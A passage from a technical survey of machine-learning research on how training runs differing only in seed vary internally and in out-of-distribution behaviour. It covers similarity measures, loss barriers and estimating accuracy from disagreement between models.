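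$$d_{\text{Proc}}=\min_R\lVert B-RA\rVert_F^2=\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2-2\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert_*.$$

The last term uses the sum of the singular values of $AB^{\top}$.

These measures can give opposite answers. Take a layer with two unrelated patterns of activity and consider two changes to it:

| Change | Effect on outputs | CCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal patterns; one becomes ten times stronger and the next layer compensates | None | 0 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
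| One pattern is a tenth as strong as the other and disappears | Possibly large | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

CKA changes little when a weak pattern is removed, although the next layer may depend on that pattern. Ding and colleagues found the same problem in BERT. They deleted patterns from the last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a simple classifier on the rest to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The CKA distance from the original layer did not exceed the distance between two seeds until 97% of the patterns were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

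PWCCA has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, one BERT model's seventh layer was closer to every other layer of the same model than to the seventh layer of a BERT model trained from a different seed.

### Distance between runs and OOD accuracy

Ding and colleagues then tested the measures against behaviour. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a population of runs and measure each run's OOD accuracy.
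2. Choose the most accurate run as the reference.
3. For every other run, calculate the distance between its activity and the reference's, and the gap between their OOD accuracies.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

Each run was compared with the best one because two inaccurate runs may make different mistakes and so differ greatly from each other. The test therefore measures whether runs that differ more from the best one also do worse. The comparison used activity from familiar inputs only.

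The first population was McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT runs, scored by accuracy on the HANS overlap items where the heuristic fails. The second was 100 smaller BERT models, from ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds each, tested on antonyms and numerical reasoning. The third was 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and tested on images with 19 kinds of corruption. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, averaged over layers and, for the images, over corruptions.

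| Runs and OOD test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT runs, HANS overlap items | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERTs, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 100 smaller BERTs, numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 ResNet-14s, corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.06 | Not calculated |

The HANS result shows that a run's activity on ordinary sentences helps predict how it will treat unusual ones. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs are ordered correctly, was 0.41 for PWCCA. This means that, of two runs, the one further from the reference also has the larger accuracy gap about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of layer also matters, especially for CKA, whose correlation was 0.66 at the seventh layer but 0.19 at the last. The correlation for PWCCA fell only from 0.65 to 0.57.

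None of the measures predicted behaviour well in the other populations. For the image classifiers, the Procrustes correlations ranged from −0.23 on altered contrast to 0.17 on one kind of noise. With 100 independent runs, a single correlation below about 0.2 in magnitude is hard to distinguish from zero, and the smaller BERTs are not independent because they share pretraining seeds.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the HANS scores were easier to predict because they varied much more. They also suggest that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning may be hard to capture together. The correlations for the image classifiers were also near zero, and the second explanation cannot apply to them because they had no separate pretraining.

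Comparing accuracy also misses disagreement on individual items. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) therefore included a test that compares individual predictions in *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They trained ten models per dataset that differed only in seed and compared every pair on familiar inputs. For BERT on film reviews, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.06 with gaps in accuracy but 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities. PWCCA, the best measure on HANS, had correlations of about −0.3 on both tests, so the models it rated as more alike tended to behave less alike.

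No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for networks that process graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses the same seed-based tests to assess a newer measure. Neither benchmark test covers OOD inputs. For those inputs, it would be most useful to compare distance with disagreement for every pair of runs.

### Spread in activity and spread in predictions

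Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, compared whole populations of runs instead of pairs. They use "representational multiplicity" for variety in the internal activity of equally accurate runs, and "predictive multiplicity" for variety in those runs' predictions. They measured predictive multiplicity by taking the standard deviation of the runs' outputs on each input and averaging it over the inputs. They measured similarity of activity with SVCCA, a form of CCA that first discards weak patterns, and averaged it over all pairs of runs.

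The researchers trained small image classifiers on four datasets, with seven learning rates, seven batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and ten seeds per setting. They compared the runs at matched accuracy, then flipped, pixelated or recoloured the test images. The table shows the correlation between how similar the networks' activity was and how much their predictions varied on the altered images. A value near −1 means that settings with more similar activity also had more similar predictions.

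| Dataset | Varying the learning rate | Varying the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | −0.98 to −0.99 | −0.75 to −0.87 |
| CIFAR-9 (CIFAR-10 without one class) | −0.98 to −0.99 | −0.57 to −0.62 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −0.99 | −0.42 to 0.19 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −0.93 to −0.98 | −0.48 to 0.22 |

Low learning rates made the runs more alike in both activity and predictions. Batch size had much less effect on activity, which may explain its weaker correlations. Each correlation is based on only seven settings, so any weaker than about 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

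The strong correlations for learning rate show that this setting affects how much runs vary in both activity and predictions, not that two runs with similar activity will make similar predictions. For instance, if high learning rates also make outputs more extreme, the standard deviation of the predictions could rise even if the runs agreed on labels as often as before. When Heljakka and colleagues replaced SVCCA with CKA, they found no correlation with predictive multiplicity.

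Another experiment used the 1,000 images on which the runs' predictions varied least. Across settings, the variation in the runs' internal activity on those images tracked the variation in their predictions on the full dataset, but the variation in their predictions on the same images did not. Internal measurements can therefore be informative even where outputs nearly agree. The comparison somewhat favours internal measurements, because choosing images on which predictions vary little also limits how much that variation can differ between settings.

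Heljakka and colleagues also argue that variety in predictions always implies variety in activity. This is true only if the layers after the measured one are the same in every run, because two networks can have identical hidden activity but different output weights. They further argue that variety in activity must produce different predictions on some possible input, but a network's hidden layer can carry an extra pattern that the output weights ignore.

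Cognitive scientists working on vision networks have treated differences between training runs as something like individual differences between people. Mehrer and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks differing only in their initial weights had substantially different internal representations. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, asked whether such networks also behave differently. They trained networks to recognise objects, digits and the orientation of stripes, using as many networks of each design as there were people in a matching human experiment (36, 60 and 20 respectively).

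On new images, the average correlation between two networks' image-by-image responses ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the task and the aspect of behaviour compared, such as accuracy or confidence. Some networks did reliably better than others or consistently favoured certain answers. The two studies show that both internals and behaviour vary, but Fung and colleagues don't report testing whether the networks with the most unusual internals also behave most unusually.

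### Loss barriers between fine-tuned models

The weights themselves offer another way to compare runs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* examines the straight line between two networks in the space of weights. A point on the line is a mixture of the two, $\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B$, where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The barrier between them is the most by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding mixture of their losses:

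$$\text{barrier}=\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big].$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3.

The researchers used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two ends have no barrier between them, but the two dips have a barrier of 0.2, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

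They calculated the gap for every pair of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT runs. Ding and colleagues had found their best correlations in the same runs, so the two results are not independent evidence. The runs formed two clusters, with small gaps within each cluster and larger ones between them. The larger cluster, of 88 runs, averaged 30.1% accuracy on the HANS overlap items where the heuristic fails, and the other 12 runs averaged 9.6%. On ordinary MNLI sentences, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%.

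The clusters corresponded to different mistakes. The 12 runs behaved as if a sentence were an unordered collection of words. The 88 runs were more sensitive to grammar, but they more often wrongly answered "entailment" when the hypothesis was a complete clause or phrase from the premise. The researchers suggest that runs that avoided this mistake had generally failed to learn the grammar that makes it possible, rather than learned a better rule.

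Cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in overlap scores, calculated from the cluster averages and standard deviations. Within the larger cluster, scores had a standard deviation of 11 points. A run's position relative to the two cluster centres predicted its score better. That correlation had an absolute value of 0.65 even when the researchers used half as many sentences to measure the loss.

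The clusters may also partly reflect how well each run learned the original task. They differ by only half a point of MNLI accuracy, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, while the difference on HANS is 1.9 times. The researchers support their own interpretation by pointing out that runs that resisted the clause-and-phrase mistake tended to do worse on MNLI, which differences in overall quality would not explain.

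The results for other tasks and models are mixed:

- On detecting duplicate questions, BERT runs again formed two clusters, but their average F1 scores on a test with rearranged words were close, at 0.436 and 0.424.
- On judging whether sentences are grammatical, one run out of 48 was separated from the rest by barriers. It did best on sentences from new sources, but a single run is weak evidence.
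- RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size without clear clusters.

The plain distance between two runs' weights separated the BERT clusters about as clearly as the convexity gap did. This distance is more meaningful here than for networks trained from scratch, because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. The researchers also tried renumbering units within attention heads to align the runs better, but the original numbering matched best.

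### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Li and colleagues looked for a visible sign of a specific rule in 270 small transformers, whose weights *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* released in 2024. The models could classify familiar bracket strings by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. Each combination of settings was trained with five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Changing either the initial weights or the data order shifted OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in some cases.

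A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", this happens at the third bracket. Li and colleagues called an attention head hierarchical if its attention from the end of the string separated these positions from the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most OOD strings, and 68% of the networks that did so had such a head. No single-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

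Li and colleagues measured how well the heads predict the rule in new networks by fitting predictors on 150 networks and testing them on the other 120. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a nesting network above a non-nesting one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
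| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention patterns are most useful for training settings that nobody has tested, since looking inside the networks is unnecessary when a setting's results are already known. They also help to distinguish seeds. In every multilayer setting with mixed outcomes, the median OOD accuracy of networks without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile for networks with one.

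A second population, of 79 transformers trained on question formation, gives a more direct test of the effect of seeds because the networks differed in little else. Li and colleagues checked each network for a head in the first three layers that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb on familiar sentences. Their figures imply that about 76% of the 59 networks with such a head mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 40% of the 20 without one, so the head helps predict which rule a network follows but is far from a reliable predictor.

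The patterns that predicted a rule did not necessarily produce it. Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention in the bracket networks with equal attention to all earlier positions. The effect depended on how the heads had behaved on OOD strings:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend most to the positions that break the nesting rule. Networks with these heads became less accurate on OOD strings without them, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply the rule.
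- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the whole string has too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the rest. Networks with these heads became more accurate without them, so the heads had been working against the rule they predicted.

Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. In the question-formation networks, removing the predictive heads' attention patterns changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning to nest, or may help on familiar strings and malfunction on unfamiliar ones. If the heads are by-products, they can still be useful predictors, but adding one to a network would not be enough to make it follow a rule.

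### Evidence for each kind of mismatch

Networks with different internals can behave similarly on OOD inputs. The bracket networks provide the most direct evidence, because about a third of those that mostly followed the nesting rule had no hierarchical head. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which have no attention heads, and every one scored above 60% on the OOD strings. This comparison changes the network's design as well as its internals, so it is weaker evidence about differences between seeds.

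*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, but only on familiar inputs. Each pair of small networks started from the same weights, learned the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 in opposite orders, and then trained on identical batches of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the CKA distance between their internal representations averaged 0.14. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the distance was 0.19 after 50,000 shared training steps. The networks in the 16 matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of images, so their behaviour did not match completely either.

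Networks with similar measured internals can still behave differently. The 88 connected BERT runs had small barriers between them, but their overlap scores varied widely. Turner and colleagues' integration networks shared the same line-attractor mechanism but made very different errors on artificial inputs. Ding and colleagues' near-zero correlations are weaker evidence, because they show only that the measures did not capture whatever made the runs' OOD accuracies differ, not that the runs had similar internals.

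A network's internals can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring the rule-breaking positions on OOD strings. Equalising attention in the bracket networks had large effects on OOD accuracy but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. An experiment on familiar strings could therefore make a part of the network look unimportant when it matters on OOD strings.

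Recording activity on the OOD inputs themselves would avoid some of these problems. This can be done without knowing the correct answers, but only if we know which unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

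## Estimating accuracy from disagreement between networks

Counting how often two networks give different answers does not require labels. If the count showed how often the networks were wrong, a hospital could estimate a classifier's accuracy on images from a new scanner without paying experts to label them. Disagreement alone sets only a lower limit on the two networks' average error rate, equal to half the disagreement rate. Estimating the error rate also requires an assumption about how often both networks are wrong on the same input.

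### When disagreement equals error

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of items could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that networks trained on separate samples of the same data disagree with each other roughly as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found nearly the same result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) for runs that share all their training data and differ only in their seeds. This surprised them, because runs that learn from the same examples might well make the same mistakes.

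The table gives their averages over 100 networks, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Difference between runs | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. They treat the share of runs that give an answer as the ensemble's probability for that answer. Take a task with the labels "yes" and "no", and consider all the inputs to which a share $q$ of runs says "yes". Two randomly chosen runs disagree when one says "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability

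$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is the right answer for a share $q$ of these inputs, and a share $1-q$ of the runs is wrong on them. On the remaining share $1-q$ of the inputs, a share $q$ of the runs is wrong. The average error is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. At $q=0.8$, both are 0.32. The same argument works for every value of $q$, so the two rates are equal over the whole test set.

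The equality does not hold for each individual input. With $q=0.8$, the runs disagree at a rate of 0.32 on every input in the group, but their error rate is 0.2 where "yes" is right and 0.8 where "no" is right. For tasks with more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues prove the equality under a weaker condition, which requires calibration only on average over the classes.

To see what happens without calibration, suppose "yes" is right for a share $p$ of the inputs instead of $q$. The error becomes $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, and subtracting the disagreement leaves

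$$\text{error}-\text{disagreement}=(q-p)(2q-1).$$

| Share of runs saying "yes" ($q$) | Share of inputs where "yes" is right ($p$) | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Disagreement underestimates error whenever the majority answer is right less often than its share of the vote. In the last row, all the networks give the same wrong answer, and the hundred BERT runs came close to this on non-entailed passives.

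### Counting wrong agreement separately

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, distinguish two ways a pair of networks can both be wrong about an input. Given a picture of a dog, the networks are in wrong agreement if both answer "cat", and in wrong disagreement if one answers "horse" and the other "cat". They argue that an ensemble's diversity depends on how far its members share errors, which overall disagreement does not measure.

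These two rates show what disagreement leaves out. Let $d$ be the disagreement between two runs, $w_a$ their rate of wrong agreement and $w_d$ their rate of wrong disagreement. Their average error is

$$\frac{d}{2}+w_a+\frac{w_d}{2}.$$

Only $d$ is measurable without labels. Error equals disagreement when the other two terms add up to exactly $d/2$, and calibration produces that balance. Several populations described earlier show how far real runs can be from it:

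| Runs and test inputs | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, CIFAR-10 | about 10% | 10.7% |
| McCoy, Min and Linzen's BERT runs, MNLI | about 16% | 6.9% |
| D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs, ObjectNet | 74% | 51% |
| D'Amour and colleagues' BiT runs, ObjectNet | 48% | 25% |

For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which were trained from scratch, the disagreement rate closely matches the error rate on familiar pictures. For the BERT runs, the two rates differ by more than a factor of two even on familiar sentences, which may be because their common pretraining led them to share more mistakes. On ObjectNet, disagreement correctly indicates that the classifiers are doing badly, but it understates the error rate by 23 percentage points for both designs.

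Hepburn and colleagues found that networks from the same low-loss region of weight space, with little or no loss barrier between them, make the same mistakes more often than networks from different regions. An error estimate based on disagreement between such networks is therefore more likely to be too low.

### The calibration condition and its critics

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that Jiang and colleagues' proof depends almost entirely on its calibration condition. If a share $p_k(x)$ of runs gives answer $k$ to input $x$, two runs agree on that input with probability

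$$\sum_k p_k(x)^2.$$

The expected agreement between two runs equals the accuracy one would expect from the runs if the vote shares were the true probabilities of the labels. Expected disagreement therefore equals the error predicted by the ensemble's probabilities. Calibration means that those probabilities are right, so it follows almost immediately that expected disagreement equals the expected true error. The same equality holds for a single calibrated network that samples its answers from its own probabilities.

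Checking calibration on a new source of data requires labels from that source, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that the gap between error and disagreement is never larger than a measure of calibration error, but computing that measure requires labels too. The bound is also loose. For the runs that differed only in initial weights, it was 9.8 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

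One could avoid needing labels by assuming that runs calibrated on familiar inputs stay calibrated on new ones. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. A reliable error estimate would be most useful on those images.

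Jiang and colleagues' own results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. They trained networks on one style of image from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and tested them on the other styles. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except in three cases, which a user could not have identified without labels: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

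In Kirsch and Gal's results, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, although the calibration measures did not explain why. If this relationship is regular enough, it may be possible to estimate error from disagreement without assuming that the two are equal.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues found such a regularity in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). They built on a 2021 result by Miller and colleagues, who had plotted many models' accuracy on familiar inputs against their accuracy on OOD inputs. On many benchmarks, the points lay close to a straight line. This line can be used to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its accuracy on familiar inputs, but drawing it requires OOD labels.

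Baek and colleagues made the same plot for agreement, with one point for each pair of networks. The horizontal position is how often the pair agrees on familiar inputs, and the vertical position is how often it agrees on OOD inputs. Whenever the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. In symbols,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}})+b,$$

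$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}})+b,$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ in both. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the points fit a line better. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar inputs.
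2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on familiar inputs and on unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Apply the probit to the agreement rates and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimated OOD accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had $a=0.870$ and $b=-0.239$. If a network has 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures, the probit of its accuracy is 1.28. The line maps this to 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 81% on the foggy pictures. The line for true accuracy, which requires labels, gives 80%.

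The second method, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement on the OOD inputs. Writing $z$ for a probit value and a bar for the average over the pair,

$$\bar{z}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}})=z(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}})+a\left[\bar{z}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}})-z(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}})\right].$$

The term in square brackets corrects for the difference between accuracy and agreement on familiar inputs. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ordinary pictures, and they agree on 92% of those pictures and 84% of foggy ones. With $a=0.870$, the equation estimates their accuracy in fog at about 81%, while using the agreement rate alone would give 84%. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks are enough to solve for each network's accuracy separately.

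The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points of accuracy. The last two rows are benchmarks on which neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely.

| OOD test set | ALine-D | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a repeat of CIFAR-10's collection) | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| fMoW (satellite images from new times and places) | 1.3 | 9.0 |
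| RxRx1 (cells from new laboratory batches) | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (animals at new camera sites) | 5.0 | 7.4 |

Users can check without OOD labels whether agreement follows a line, which is an advantage over assuming calibration. On Camelyon17, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, a clear sign that the estimate was unreliable there. But the match between the accuracy and agreement lines has been observed, not proved. Baek and colleagues found it in neural networks but not in other kinds of model, such as random forests, even where those models' accuracies lay on a line.

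The method is poorly suited to comparing runs that differ only in their seeds. Fitting a line requires networks with a range of accuracies, and these runs would form a single cluster of points. Baek and colleagues used networks of many designs, and also showed that saved versions from one training run can supply the range. With saved versions, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. ALine-S also gives the same OOD estimate to every network with the same accuracy on familiar inputs, so it cannot be used to predict which of several equally accurate runs will fail on new inputs. It works best where such runs differ little. ALine-D can give them different estimates because it uses each run's agreement with the others on the OOD inputs.

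### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Light fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their pretrained values, so runs that start from the same model might agree too much on OOD inputs for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making fine-tuned runs differ: different random initial weights for the output layer, a different order of training examples, and a different random tenth of the training data.

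Only random output layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, runs agreed almost as often on OOD inputs as on familiar ones, so the method underestimated the loss of accuracy. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score. For example, an error of 10% on a true score of 60 means an estimate of 54 or 66.

| Difference between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI sentence pairs |
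|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Sample of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The image results come from CLIP with its pretrained weights frozen and only the output layer trained. The text results come from GPT-2 and OPT models with all their weights fine-tuned, and the choice of randomness made less difference for these models. The same paper found that this choice hardly mattered for networks trained from scratch, which agrees with Summers and Dinneen's results on accuracy.

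The paper also combined language models with different pretraining, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. After fine-tuning, all lay on the same accuracy line for question answering and text classification, and their agreement followed it closely. Estimates of the score on Reddit questions were off by about 3.5%, compared with 27% for plain agreement. These averages leave out test sets on which agreement did not follow a line. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test long written answers.

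### Ranking models in ODP-Bench

A user choosing between models may only need to know which will do best on new data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting OOD performance, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. It scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies. The method based on agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 test sets, and no other method did so on as many.

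| Test set | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| RxRx1 | 0.979 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen because a leading model misclassified them) | 0.197 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.162 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 |

Disagreement can rank models correctly even where it does not equal their error rates. If disagreement were half the error rate for every model, treating it as the error rate would overstate accuracy, but the ranking would still be correct. Agreement-on-the-line also uses each model's accuracy on familiar inputs, so some of its success may reflect the tendency of models that do better on familiar inputs to do better on unfamiliar ones.

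The failures on CelebA and CheXpert are more informative about shared mistakes. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training pictures are women, so models learn to use sex as a cue and confidently misclassify blond men. Every model learns this shortcut from the training data, so agreement between models is no sign that they are right. The CelebA test has only 180 pictures, so noise may explain some of the poor ranking, but all ten methods scored below 0.7 on it. When Yu and colleagues tested single object categories from PACS, where no such shortcut was involved, agreement scored between 0.68 and 0.92.

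*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a foundation model that learned from different data, on the grounds that estimates based only on the model under test become unreliable when its predictions are biased. The outside model helps only if it does not share that bias. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) gives a reason for caution. On its measure of excess agreement, two language models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178, while human readers scored 0.040 with one another. The models' agreement with readers also rose, but no model clearly exceeded the human figure. Readers' judgements are not a test of correctness, but the results show that models can agree far more with each other than with readers.

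Comparing several large models also takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to use one vision model's internal activity to predict how differently other models would represent the same picture. Its predictions correlated with the measured differences at about 0.70 to 0.77. This could reduce the computation needed to find pictures that models represent differently, but it would not reveal mistakes the models share.

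### When independently trained networks must agree

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that under certain conditions independently trained models must give similar numerical predictions, whether or not those predictions are accurate. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, let $D$ be the average squared difference between their outputs. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, applied to two models, gives

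$$D=2\left[\text{MSE}(f_1)+\text{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\text{MSE}(\bar{f})\right],$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\bar{f}$ is the average of the two models. Two models can therefore differ greatly only if averaging them would greatly reduce the error.

Two networks of size $n$, placed side by side with their outputs averaged, form a network of size $2n$. Its error cannot be lower than $R_{2n}$, the lowest error that any network of that size can achieve. If both original networks are close to the best possible error for their own size, $R_n$, then approximately

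$$D\le 4\,(R_n-R_{2n}).$$

If doubling a network's size would reduce its error only from 0.30 to 0.29, the average squared difference between two networks of the original size is at most 0.04. The limit is the same if the error would fall from 0.90 to 0.89. Agreement in this case shows that a larger network would do little better, but it doesn't show that the present ones are accurate.

The theorem has demanding conditions. It assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network among all those of a given size, but ordinary training may find a worse one. It also averages only over inputs from the training distribution, so two networks could satisfy the limit and still differ widely on OOD inputs.

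### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Far from the training data, low disagreement can have a different cause. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards one constant prediction. This is roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. It is the average training label for a network that predicts numbers under squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier.

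In their explanation, training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns of activity that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity that matches those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

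The researchers found the drift on eight datasets of images and text, with three kinds of loss and with both convolutional networks and transformers, but there were exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs drifted towards the constant on blurred pictures but predicted higher ages on pictures with speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

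Kang and colleagues measured the distance between predictions and the constant, not the distance between runs. But the constant depends only on the training labels and the loss, so it is the same for every run, and predictions that are all close to it must be close to one another. Suppose two runs estimate the age of a 70-year-old, and the average age in training was 40. As the picture becomes stranger, both estimates shrink towards 40:

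| Strength of the remaining signal | Estimates | Variance across runs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 64, 76 | 36 | 36 |
| Half | 52, 58 | 9 | 234 |
| None | 40, 40 | 0 | 900 |

The variance falls to zero while the error grows 25-fold. Moderate changes to the inputs often make networks disagree more, as they did for image classifiers shown sketches, so disagreement may first rise and then fall as inputs move further from the training data. Low disagreement on very strange inputs could then mean that the networks are hardly responding to them.

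For classifiers, the effect depends on whether one compares labels or probabilities. If 95% of the training examples were healthy patients, runs that drift to the constant prediction will all output the label "healthy". If the training data contained ten equally common classes, these runs will all give each class a probability near 10%. Their probabilities will nearly match, but small differences will determine which class is most probable, so the predicted labels may often differ.

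Comparing the outputs with the constant prediction is a simple check that requires no OOD labels. Another is to see whether a network's answers are concentrated in a few classes, though this can mislead when most of the new inputs come from a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, found that measures combining a network's confidence with the spread of its answers across classes generally predicted accuracy better than either alone.

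Kang and colleagues also show how to make the drift useful. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any class is −3.5, which is less than the 0 for declining, so a network that drifts towards this prediction declines. As the inputs became less like the training data, these networks declined more often and received higher rewards than ordinary classifiers, which almost never declined.

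## Language models pretrained or fine-tuned from several seeds

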